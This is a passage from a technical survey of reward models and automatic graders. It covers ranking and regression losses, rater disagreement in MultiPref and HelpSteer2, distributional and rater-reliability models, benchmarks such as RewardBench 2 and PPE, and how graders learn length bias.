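$$\max\{0,\;d(s,h^+)-d(s,h^-)+\epsilon\}+\max\{0,\;d(r,h^+)-d(r,h^-)+\epsilon\}$$

This triplet margin loss is zero only when the better translation is closer than the worse one to both the source and the reference, by at least the margin $\epsilon$. To score a new translation, the grader computes $1/(1+f)$, where $f$ is the harmonic mean of the translation's distances from the source and the reference. The score therefore has a fixed maximum of 1, unlike a Bradley–Terry score.

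Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, the triplet loss ignores a correctly ordered pair once the margin is met. The two losses also treat divided votes differently. Suppose 62% of raters prefer one translation, and let $\Delta$ be how much closer it is to the reference than the other one. The average of the reference term is

$$0.62\max(0,\epsilon-\Delta)+0.38\max(0,\epsilon+\Delta)$$

which is lowest at $\Delta=\epsilon$. A majority of 51% or 99% would give the same answer, so the gap shows which translation won but not by how much. With the Bradley–Terry loss, a larger majority produces a wider gap.

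On data from the 2019 round of WMT, an annual translation evaluation, the ranking grader matched human rankings better than both regression graders in 15 of 18 language pairs. But it had trained on the kind of judgement used in the test. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) ran a fairer comparison in *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* by training a regression grader on the ratings behind the ranked pairs. When I convert their correlations into pairwise accuracy, the two graders performed almost equally well. Ranking scored 79.4% and regression 79.0% for translations from English, and ranking scored 66.7% and regression 67.0% for translations into English.

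The ranking grader used a smaller language model than the regression grader because training with the ranking loss was unstable on larger models. It therefore did well for its size, but it couldn't benefit from a better base model. It was also worse than the regression grader at ordering whole translation systems by their average scores. Among the top five systems for each language pair, its rank correlation with human judgement averaged 0.547, compared with 0.653 for regression. Rei and colleagues attribute this to the lack of close pairs in the training data, which left the grader with only clear-cut cases to learn from. Uneven score gaps may also contribute, since an average over many sentences is reliable only if a given gap means the same thing for each sentence.

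Most later translation graders, including newer versions of COMET and Google's MetricX, used regression. *ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) returned to the Bradley–Terry loss, with pairs made from ratings and a margin equal to the difference between the two ratings. Its grader ordered 85.8% of pairs of translation systems correctly, compared with 82.8% for COMET-22, a regression grader built on the same base model. On individual translations, the figures were 55.4% and 54.5%. The comparison used the published COMET-22 grader, so differences in training data may explain some of the gain.

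The ranking loss also worked better with a penalty on extreme scores. In a 2-billion-parameter version trained with the plain loss, scores drifted up to an average of 17, and average accuracy was 65.9%. Penalizing scores outside the range −3 to 3 raised accuracy to 72.9%. The scores may have drifted because widening the gaps between them lowered the loss, while nothing held their overall level in place. This is more likely than Tan and Monz's suggestion that the grader had learned to lower its loss by raising every score, because raising all scores equally leaves the loss unchanged.

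### A perfect order with every mark wrong

Exams need a mark as well as an order. Researchers on essay scoring usually measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. If $h$ is the human mark and $g$ the grader's, it equals

$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[(h-g)^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}[(h-g)^2]}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(h,g)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)+\mathrm{Var}(g)+(\bar h-\bar g)^2}$$

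where the random average pairs each human mark with the grader's mark for a randomly drawn essay. Suppose a human rater gives five essays 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90.

| Grader's marks | Pairs in the right order | Marks exactly right | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 100% | 0 of 5 | 0.80 |
| 71, 72, 73, 74, 75 | 100% | 0 of 5 | 0.19 |
| 60, 50, 70, 90, 80 | 80% | 1 of 5 | 0.80 |

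Pairwise accuracy is the same for the top two rows, although the marks in the second are nearly useless. Correlation has the same weakness, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, a review of 65 studies.

Ranking scores can be hard to interpret on their own. On RewardBench, the best grader from Wang and colleagues gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or worse one in its pair. The researchers therefore recommend regression graders for filtering data by a fixed pass mark.

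### Turning ranks into marks

Answers with known marks can supply the absolute score level that rankings don't provide. When Züfle and colleagues gave their grader another translation of the same sentence without its human score, its average error was 28.5 points out of 100. Adding that score cut the error to 21.9, and providing five scored translations cut it to 13.7.

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-Then-Score*, apply this idea to essays, using one language model to rank and another to mark:

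1. For each marked training essay, they draw five essays with different marks and label the higher-marked essay in each pair as better.
2. They train the ranker to read two essays and name the better one. It also receives ten measurements of each text, chosen from a list that includes word counts and sentence lengths.
3. The ranker compares a new essay with reference essays whose marks are known, starting near the middle of the scale. If the new essay beats those marked 70, for example, the next comparison is with a higher mark.
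4. The search ends with a small set of candidate marks. The scorer reads these with the essay and writes the final mark.

The ranker is a generative judge trained by next-word prediction, so this comparison tests the value of ranking rather than of the Bradley–Terry loss. While training the scorer, the researchers put errors in some candidate sets so that it wouldn't rely completely on candidate sets in general.

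Using candidate marks raised weighted kappa from 0.746 to 0.765 on 8,597 essays from a Chinese exam for foreign learners. On English school essays, it rose from 0.781 to 0.798 with a Llama scorer and from 0.783 to 0.794 with a Mistral scorer. An earlier method that compares each essay with up to 50 others did better on the English essays, at 0.817.

Ranking alone accounts for little of the Chinese gain. Without the ten text measurements, the ranker raised kappa only to 0.751. The measurements helped only with ranking, since adding them to the scorer's input lowered kappa to 0.719.

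Cai and colleagues also trained one model on both tasks in turn. It reached 0.752 when it learned to score first, but only 0.509 when it learned to rank first. Wang and colleagues found a similar but much smaller effect on RewardBench, where regression after ranking scored 92.2, below regression alone. They attribute this to the wide range of ranking scores, which makes the initial regression errors huge. This explanation can't apply to the essay result, because the essay model writes its marks as text.

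### Training on both at once

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train a model on ranking and rating prediction together rather than one after the other. A shared network feeds two linear layers, one that produces a ranking score and one that predicts ratings for several qualities. The loss is the sum of the standard pairwise loss and the regression loss.

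The table gives RewardBench scores for each layer. Random guessing would score about 50.

| Base model and training data | Ranking alone | Ranking, joint | Regression alone | Regression, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2 ratings | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback ratings | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2 ratings | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
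| Mistral 7B, 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback ratings | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3B, UltraFeedback ratings and pairs made from them | 52.9 | 56.4 | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Llama 3B, HelpSteer2 ratings and pairs made from them | – | 56.9 | 51.3 | 56.8 |

In the first four rows, the joint graders saw more labels than either grader trained alone, which could explain the gains. The last two rows are a better test because the pairs came from the ratings themselves. Joint training still improved regression by 5.5 to 6.3 points.

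Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit with Fisher information. Their proof adds the information from the comparisons to the information from the ratings, so the shared network's parameters become more certain and both layers more accurate. This is reasonable when the two datasets are independent. But if the ratings determine the pairs, then

$$p(\text{ratings},\text{pairs}\mid\theta)=p(\text{ratings}\mid\theta)$$

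and the pairs add no information at all. The argument therefore predicts no improvement in regression in the last two rows, where there was a clear one. It could still explain why the ranking layer improved, since ratings show how far apart two answers are and the converted pairs don't.

A different explanation for the regression gain is that the ranking loss changes which errors matter most. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors in the predicted ratings of two answers to the same prompt, then

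$$e_1^2+e_2^2=\tfrac12(e_1-e_2)^2+\tfrac12(e_1+e_2)^2$$

The term with $e_1-e_2$ is the error in the gap between the answers, and the term with $e_1+e_2$ is the error in their shared level. Regression penalises both equally, but RewardBench depends only on the gap. A weak grader may spend much of its training learning which prompts tend to get high ratings. Adding a ranking loss puts more weight on differences between answers, even if the pairs contain no new information.

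This would also explain why converted pairs didn't help Wang and colleagues, whose 70-billion-parameter regression grader already ordered answers well. The regression graders in the last two rows barely beat guessing, so they had far more room to improve. A direct test would be to train on the ratings alone, with extra weight on the gap term in the regression loss. If that produced most of the 5.5 to 6.3 point gain, developers with ratings could get most of the gain without a ranking loss.

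## Datasets in which several raters judge each pair

Most of the graders described so far learned from one label per pair, which was either one person's judgment or a majority label merged from several votes. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked with the creators of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, to release the individual votes behind the merged labels. These votes show how often raters disagree and what a grader learns from the pairs they disagree on.

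### How often raters disagree

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four raters. Each rater either chose an answer and marked the preference as slight or significant, or declared a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five raters, who scored each answer's helpfulness separately on a scale of 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between the two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

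One study counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater's preference was significant. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement between raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both "fair" on the conventional scale.

The two percentages are not directly comparable, because extra raters create extra chances to disagree. If 85% of raters favoured one answer in every pair, three raters would split on 38% of pairs and four raters on 48%. Kappa doesn't depend on the number of raters in this way, and it was also lower for MultiPref, so its raters probably did agree less.

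The original public release of HelpSteer2 contained only about 10,000 pairs because it excluded samples on which raters disagreed strongly. Rater agreement measured on that release is therefore too high, and a grader trained on it learns from fewer of the pairs that raters disagree about.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues listed ten causes of disagreement after reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them coded 50 new pairs from each, and could assign several causes to one pair. Their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that here gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62.

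| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% | Two ways of pretending to be a database server |
| Length | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 on gold and silver necklaces |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A numbered list or headings |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Two accounts of Schrödinger's cat |
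| Safety | 16% | 0% | Whether to describe physical punishment for pets |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Attempting a garbled sum or declining it |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | A video game about overthrowing the government |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Two replies to a loaded question about Latinos |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% | Two wrong algorithms for a number theory problem |

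Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes, and that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influence over 75% of them. The samples are small, so a figure like 38% could be off by ten percentage points or more.

The coding also can't rule out careless raters. The "errors" in the table are faults in the answers, which some raters may miss or excuse, and there is no category for clicking the wrong button. If a distracted rater picked the wrong necklace answer, a coder would see that one answer had 356 words and the other 53, and attribute the disagreement to length. Answers probably also differ in length on many pairs that raters agree about. Coding a sample of those pairs for the same features would show whether length differences are more common where raters disagree.

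### Confident predictions on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry graders from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, either on majority labels or with each rater's vote treated as a separate comparison. They measured the probability each grader assigned to the item it scored higher in each held-out pair.

| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every vote |
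|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters declared a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Preferences diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |
| All pairs | 0.762 | 0.647 | 0.725 | 0.688 |

The MultiPref grader trained on majority labels was slightly more confident on contested pairs than on agreed ones. Training on every vote lowered its confidence by 13.5 points on contested pairs and 11.7 points on agreed pairs, so its confidence was still almost the same on both groups. The HelpSteer2 graders were less confident on contested pairs than on agreed ones, by 3 points with majority labels and 4 points with every vote.

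Training on every vote did make the grader's average confidence more accurate. On MultiPref, the grader trained on majority labels matched 66.3% of individual votes, with an average confidence of 76.2%. The grader trained on every vote matched 64.8%, with an average confidence of 64.7%. However, it could not identify the pairs on which raters disagreed.

Part of the reason may be that one score per answer usually can't match the vote shares on every pair.

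Generative judges had a similar problem. A widely used judging prompt led the judge to pick a winner on 73.8% of contested MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner on 57.3% of contested pairs and 64.6% of agreed ones. When raters disagreed over whether a model should comply with a request, the judge picked the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

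### What a majority label discards

Suppose three raters choose answer A and one chooses B. A majority label records only that A won, so training aims at a probability of 1, as it does for a unanimous pair. If $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's, the loss from training on every vote is

$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta)=-\tfrac{3}{4}\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac{1}{4}\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is lowest at $\sigma(\Delta)=0.75$, or a gap of $\log 3\approx1.10$.

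| Vote | Target with a majority label | Target with every vote | Gap at the every-vote target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 1 | 1 | Unlimited |
| 3–1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 2–2 | No majority | 0.5 | 0 |

If the gap is already 3, every-vote training pushes the scores back together with a force of 0.20, while majority training still pushes them apart with a force of 0.05, because the majority label treats a 3–1 vote the same as a unanimous one. The two methods can also rank different answers first, since vote shares and majority labels lead to different voting rules.

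Four votes measure the population's preference only roughly. If all raters were evenly divided, four of them would split 3–1 half the time and be unanimous one time in eight. If 90% favoured A, four raters would still split 3–1 for A 29% of the time. Some of the "agreed" pairs in the results above were therefore contested pairs on which four people happened to agree.

A single vote can't show whether raters disagree about a pair. In one dataset, 75% of raters might favour the better answer on every pair, while in another they might unanimously favour it on half the pairs and split evenly on the rest. With one vote per pair, the better answer wins 75% of the time in both. A second vote per pair would reveal the difference, because two raters agree 62.5% of the time in the first dataset and 75% in the second.

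A grader trained on one vote per pair can still learn the vote shares for pairs that resemble many others in the data, but not for a pair unlike the rest.

### Error or taste

A 3–1 vote for A has two explanations. Every rater might have a 75% chance of choosing A on any occasion, in which case the dissenting vote is an error that more votes will average out. Or three-quarters of raters might always choose A and the rest always choose B, in which case averaging hides a real difference in taste. The expected votes from a random group of raters are identical in both cases.

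The pairwise loss treats the two cases alike, and Siththaranjan and colleagues count both as hidden context.

Asking the same raters again, once they have had time to forget their first judgement, would distinguish the two cases. A rater would repeat their own choice 62.5% of the time in the first case and always in the second. Recording who made each judgement also helps if each person judges many pairs. Someone who prefers short answers will repeatedly disagree with the other raters on pairs that differ in length, while careless errors should show no such pattern.

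A third test is whether raters agree more when they judge more carefully, as the researchers did after discussing the Reddit summaries. Similarly, giving raters a search engine should settle a dispute over whether an algorithm is wrong, but not one over whether 356 words about necklaces is too many.

### Graders that predict a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed graders that output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. Zhang and colleagues built a version that predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. The difference between two answers' scores then follows a bell curve, which they divided into five regions. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. The same cut-offs apply to negative differences. Training makes the area under the curve in each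 region match the share of raters who chose that judgment.

For example, suppose A's mean is 1 point above B's. If the difference has a standard deviation of 1, the grader predicts that 31% of raters significantly prefer A and 0.6% significantly prefer B. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts 43% and 20%. An ordinary score gap can't represent the second pattern, in which many raters on each side have a strong preference.

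The researchers used AUROC to test whether graders could find contested pairs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn contested pair gets a higher disagreement rating than a randomly drawn one the raters agreed on, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Grader | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
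| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, two-way choices only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, all five responses | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted shares of ratings from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional grader on each dataset improved AUROC by about 0.16 over the ordinary grader. These graders were still far from reliable at detecting disagreement, although a perfect score is impossible because raters sometimes agree by chance. If 95% of raters agreed on half the pairs and 65% on the rest, a grader that predicted these percentages exactly for every pair would score only 0.81 against labels from four raters.

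The gain also depended on labels that recorded ties and strength of preference. The version that used only two-way choices was much less accurate. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that two-way choices can't determine the scale of such a grader, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. If raters compare only answers to the same prompt, the scale could even differ between prompts, which would make the standard deviations hard to compare. The fixed cut-offs for ties and significant preferences set the scale.

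Fang and colleagues instead add two labels to each answer, recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high one $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the normal deviates of the probabilities of passing, then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

With thresholds at −1 and 1, an answer that passes the first 90% of the time and the second 30% has a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 1.11. The method outperformed other graders on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two further datasets. However, existing reward models or language-model judges supplied the threshold labels, so the spread the method learns may partly reflect how predictable those models are rather than how much people disagree.

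An ensemble of graders can also represent disagreement among raters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains several graders on vote shares, which requires at least two independent judgements of every answer. Such data are scarce enough that the paper used reward models as the voters in one of its datasets.

Distributional graders can also help clean up benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues used one to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, which tests language models with a generative judge. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always favoured complying. In six others, a model asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and that model lost in five of the six.

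### Estimating each rater's reliability

If the data include rater identities, a model can estimate how much to trust each person. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that rater $r$ judges properly with probability $q_r$ and otherwise guesses:

$$P(r\text{ chooses A over B})=q_r\,\sigma(\Delta)+\frac{1-q_r}{2}$$

The algorithm alternates between estimating the scores and the probability that each vote was a proper judgement. If $q_r$ is 0.8 and the current scores give A a 90% chance, a vote for A gets a weight of 0.88 and a vote for B gets 0.44. A dissenting vote therefore counts about half as much, whether it was careless or sincere.

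In a study of 28 image-compression models, Aczel and colleagues repeatedly resampled the raters and checked which model ranked first. With unscreened raters, their method found the best compression model 61% of the time, compared with 24% for a Bradley–Terry model that weighted all raters equally. With screened raters, both methods found it about 99% of the time. Agreement with the full reference ranking barely changed in either case. The method needs several raters who each make many comparisons, and the experiment ranked a fixed list of items rather than training a grader to score new ones.

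*RE-PO* (2025) applied a similar idea to MultiPref, with a reliability parameter for each of the 227 raters in its training data. Language models trained with these weights did better on AlpacaEval 2 than models trained with ordinary DPO. The method estimated that most raters were reliable and gave less weight to the votes of a sizeable group. Those raters may have been careless or may have shared a minority taste. Checking how often they agree with one another would help to decide, because raters with a shared taste would agree more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

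Two chatbot users rarely judge the same pair of answers. To estimate how attentive a user is without such overlap, Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, show each user answers from a stronger and a weaker model. A user who picks the stronger model only half the time is probably not paying attention. But a user who picks it 60% of the time could be fully attentive, with the stronger model better on 60% of prompts, or attentive only 20% of the time, with the stronger model always better. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of examples to estimate the stronger model's true win rate. Even then, a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style would look inattentive.

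Minority tastes are most at risk when the model can reverse votes. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the score gap by a trust value for each rater, which can be negative. Raters who consistently oppose the learned scores get a negative value, which reverses their votes. The method needs no repeated labels, and in simulations it found the right direction in about 99% of cases where most raters were reliable. It also worked in simulated robot control. But if the learned scores favored long answers and some raters sincerely preferred short ones, the method would count those raters' votes as support for long answers.

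Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) show in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* that when language-model judges differ in sensitivity, pooling their votes without accounting for those differences biases the scores, and more data only narrows the margins of error around the wrong values. For example, suppose half the judges respond to twice the true gap and half guess. A true gap of 1 then produces a fitted gap of 0.80, and a true gap of 2 produces only 1.05.

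### Margins scaled to agreement

The margin that some developers subtract from the score gap can also depend on agreement, so that a 4–0 vote gets a larger margin than a 3–1 vote. This requires several votes per pair but no rater identities. The result differs from training on every vote because the 3–1 pair still has a single winner, with a target probability of 1. The larger margin only makes training push the unanimous pair's scores apart more strongly.

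Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid choosing the size of the margin. They use agreement only to rank comparisons by strength, within groups where it is likely to mean the same thing. If a unanimous pair has a gap of $\Delta_1$ and a contested one a gap of $\Delta_2$, training maximises

$$\frac{e^{\Delta_1}}{e^{\Delta_1}+e^{\Delta_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{\Delta_2}}{e^{\Delta_2}+1}$$

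This loss rewards a positive gap on both pairs and a wider one on the unanimous pair. When the group has only one pair, it reduces to the ordinary pairwise loss. In simulations that used response times to indicate strength, the method matched the ordinary loss with 61–83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues also report better data efficiency for language-model graders trained with rater agreement.

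Agreement among raters is a poor guide to how strongly each of them feels. In 74 of the 500 MultiPref test pairs, some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. A small margin fits the divided vote, but it treats these pairs much like pairs on which no rater has a strong preference. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets the margin from the grader's own confidence, so it needs no extra votes. This improved the ranking of role-playing answers by 13% but provides no new information about raters.

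### More raters or more pairs

With a fixed budget of $B$ votes, developers can put $k$ votes on each of $B/k$ pairs. If the aim is to estimate an average over many pairs, such as how often people prefer one model to another, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{k\,\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}{B}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between pairs and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between raters on the same pair. One vote per pair is best. If the two variances are equal, using four votes per pair makes the estimate's variance 2.5 times as large. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about repeated labels when estimating a model's average score.

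When training a grader, a second vote on a pair adds information about the same difference in features, while a new pair can add information about a different one. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared collecting more votes per item with labeling more items, using emotion labels. Spreading votes over more items was better in all 15 budget comparisons, significantly so in 14. Extra votes on the same item helped predict the rest of the panel's votes, but with diminishing returns. On one dataset, the first extra vote reduced the prediction loss by 0.583 and the second by 0.221. Emotion labels are not comparisons of answers, and the paper warns against treating the result as a universal rule.

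Measuring disagreement requires more raters per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) calculated how many raters per item are needed to compare two models reliably. Accounting for each rater's habits across items raised the best number from 40 to 100 on one safety dataset and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. Both of the higher numbers are far above the four raters in MultiPref.

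A developer who only needs the overall agreement rate can collect far fewer votes. A second vote on about 1,000 randomly chosen pairs estimates the rate to within 3 percentage points, and the rest of the budget can go to new pairs. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reserves its data with several votes per pair for testing. It divides MultiPref into unanimous, divergent and mostly tied pairs, so that results on contested pairs can be seen separately from the overall average.

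Another option is to collect extra votes where they are most likely to matter. For spoken and written answers, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that a single rater matched the full panel's choice on 76–78% of prompts where an AI rater found a wide gap, but on only 49–52% where the gap was narrowest. It recommends two raters for wide gaps and three for the rest, which cuts the cost of rating the wide-gap prompts by a third. But an AI rater can be confident about a pair that divides people, as the MultiPref graders were, and the rule would then assign only two raters to a pair that needs more.

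## Tests on unfamiliar material and known biases

Developers train a grader to judge unlabelled answers, which can be unfamiliar in several ways at once. Users type new prompts, newer models write the answers, different people read them, and the subject may be missing from the training data. The usual test on held-out comparisons covers almost none of this, because a random split puts the same raters, answering models and subjects in both the training and test sets.

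| What is new | Example | Does a random held-out set test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A question that nobody asked during data collection | Yes, if all pairs from one prompt stay on the same side |
| Answering models | Answers from a model released a year later | No |
| Raters | Nurses instead of crowd workers | No |
| Subject | Tax law, after training on Reddit posts | No |

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested judges separately on unseen questions and on answers from unseen models. All the judges lost some accuracy on unseen questions. They did fairly well on answers from older models, but most had trouble with answers from newer ones. The trouble with newer models matters more because developers use graders to train the next model. Training also produces unfamiliar answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a grader's generalisation gap as the difference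 between how well it predicts on the training comparisons and how well it predicts on answers from the model it has helped to train.

Moving to another dataset usually changes the prompts, answers and raters together. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained strong models on preference labels from weaker models. The resulting graders could look successful on held-out pairs from the same dataset and still fail on others.

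Graders are hardest to test on new raters. *RMGAP* (2026) approximates this test by taking four answers in different styles and having a language model write a separate prompt to suit each one, so the best answer changes with the prompt. The best of the listed graders ordered 70% of pairs correctly. Real raters are harder to match because the prompt usually doesn't state their tastes.

Overall accuracy can also hide a failure in one subject. If medical questions make up 5% of a test, a grader that is right on only 40% of them and on 75% of the rest still scores 73%.

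### What current benchmarks contain

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part contains 16,038 choices by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users between answers from 20 leading models. The other part has 2,555 problems with checkable answers, covering maths, code, science, general knowledge and following precise instructions. For each problem, one model wrote 32 answers and a program checked which were right. The grader has to prefer a right answer to a wrong one from the same model, so it can't succeed by recognising a better model's style.

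*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a summary of the benchmark by Frick, Li and colleagues, reports that on the harder prompts from Chatbot Arena, the best group of language-model judges matched 68.6% of votes and the best reward model matched 66.6%. Each label is a single vote, so the ceiling for these figures is unknown. Scores on the checkable problems have risen considerably since 2024, when the best reward model got 69%. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report 74.4% for their own 20-billion-parameter judge and 87.0% for GPT-5. A judge that can solve these problems itself has an advantage in grading them, but this doesn't help it predict people's tastes.

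*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests graders on 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people had typed to a chatbot, so they are less likely to be in a grader's training data. In five of the six subject areas, the grader must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a generative judge, with the paper's highest-scoring grader, a scalar Skywork model with 8 billion parameters.

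| Area | Task | Skywork grader | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Avoid answers with false claims | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | Check rules such as "answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Maths | Find the correct solution | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | Comply or refuse as appropriate | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | Reject off-topic answers | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | Treat equally valid answers alike | 81.2 | 81.1 |
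| Average | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The "ties" questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have many right answers. A grader does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. Pairwise accuracy doesn't show whether a grader strongly prefers "red" to "green".

Leading graders score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Some of the drop comes from the format, because graders must pick the right answer from four instead of two. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a grader that orders 94% of pairs correctly will find the right answer among four about 86% of the time. Most of the drop must therefore come from harder material or from graders having adapted to the older benchmark.

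### Whether a high score leads to a better model

Frick and colleagues tested this with nine well-known graders. Each grader scored an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to 8,000 prompts, with 16 answers per prompt. For each grader, the researchers then used DPO to train a copy of the model to prefer the top-scored answer to another of the 16. They collected 12,190 votes on the resulting models from Chatbot Arena users. The nine trained models got ratings from 1,172 to 1,216, while the original got 1,178. The 44-point gap between the highest and lowest ratings means that the top model would beat the bottom one about 56% of the time. Four of the nine rated slightly below the original, although the differences were within the margin of error.

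PPE scores correlated with these ratings at 0.77, and accuracy on human votes was the best single predictor. Judging each grader by its weaker categories raised the correlation to 0.80, possibly because training exploits a grader's weakest areas. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. These figures are uncertain because with only nine graders, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many metrics before picking the best, which makes the top results less reliable.

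Malik and colleagues tested best-of-n selection with a larger sample. They used 113 graders to pick the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests, and the results correlated at 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. These graders ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get than among nine leading graders.

The result was different in reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues trained one model, Tulu 3 8B, with 17 graders. Graders that scored anywhere from 50 to 68 on RewardBench 2 raised its average on nine tests from 54.1 to about 60, so extra accuracy within that range made little difference. Performance was much worse if the grader came from a different base model than Tulu 3 8B, even a close relative, or had learned from a different set of prompts. Some of the highest-scoring graders were in this group. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers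 to copy a successful grader's training recipe instead of using the grader itself.

This fits the theory, since reinforcement learning depends on more than the order of the answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that ranking accuracy treats every error as harmful, although errors affect training differently. Overrating an answer that the model never writes does no damage, while overrating one it often writes can stop the model from improving. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already questioned whether accuracy on a fixed set of pairs predicts how well the trained model will perform.

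### How a surface feature earns a score

A grader can learn to reward length even if no rater cares about it. Suppose raters always choose the more accurate answer, and that answer happens to be longer in 70% of pairs. At the start of training, every pair has equal influence on the grader. The weight on length rises because 70% of pairs push it up and only 30% push it down.

Suppose the grader can also detect accuracy, but only well enough to be right 65% of the time, regardless of length. The loss is then lowest when the score gap is

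$$\Delta=\pm\log\frac{0.65}{0.35}\;\pm\;\log\frac{0.70}{0.30}=\pm0.62\pm0.85$$

where each sign is positive if that clue favours the first answer. Length always outweighs the sign of accuracy, so the grader picks the longer answer every time.

| Grader | Accuracy on the original kind of pairs | Accuracy if length is unrelated to quality |
|---|---|---|
| Uses length | 70% | 50% |
| Ignores length | 65% | 65% |

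The worse grader has higher held-out accuracy here. The data causes the error as much as the loss does, because any method that predicts these labels well will use length.

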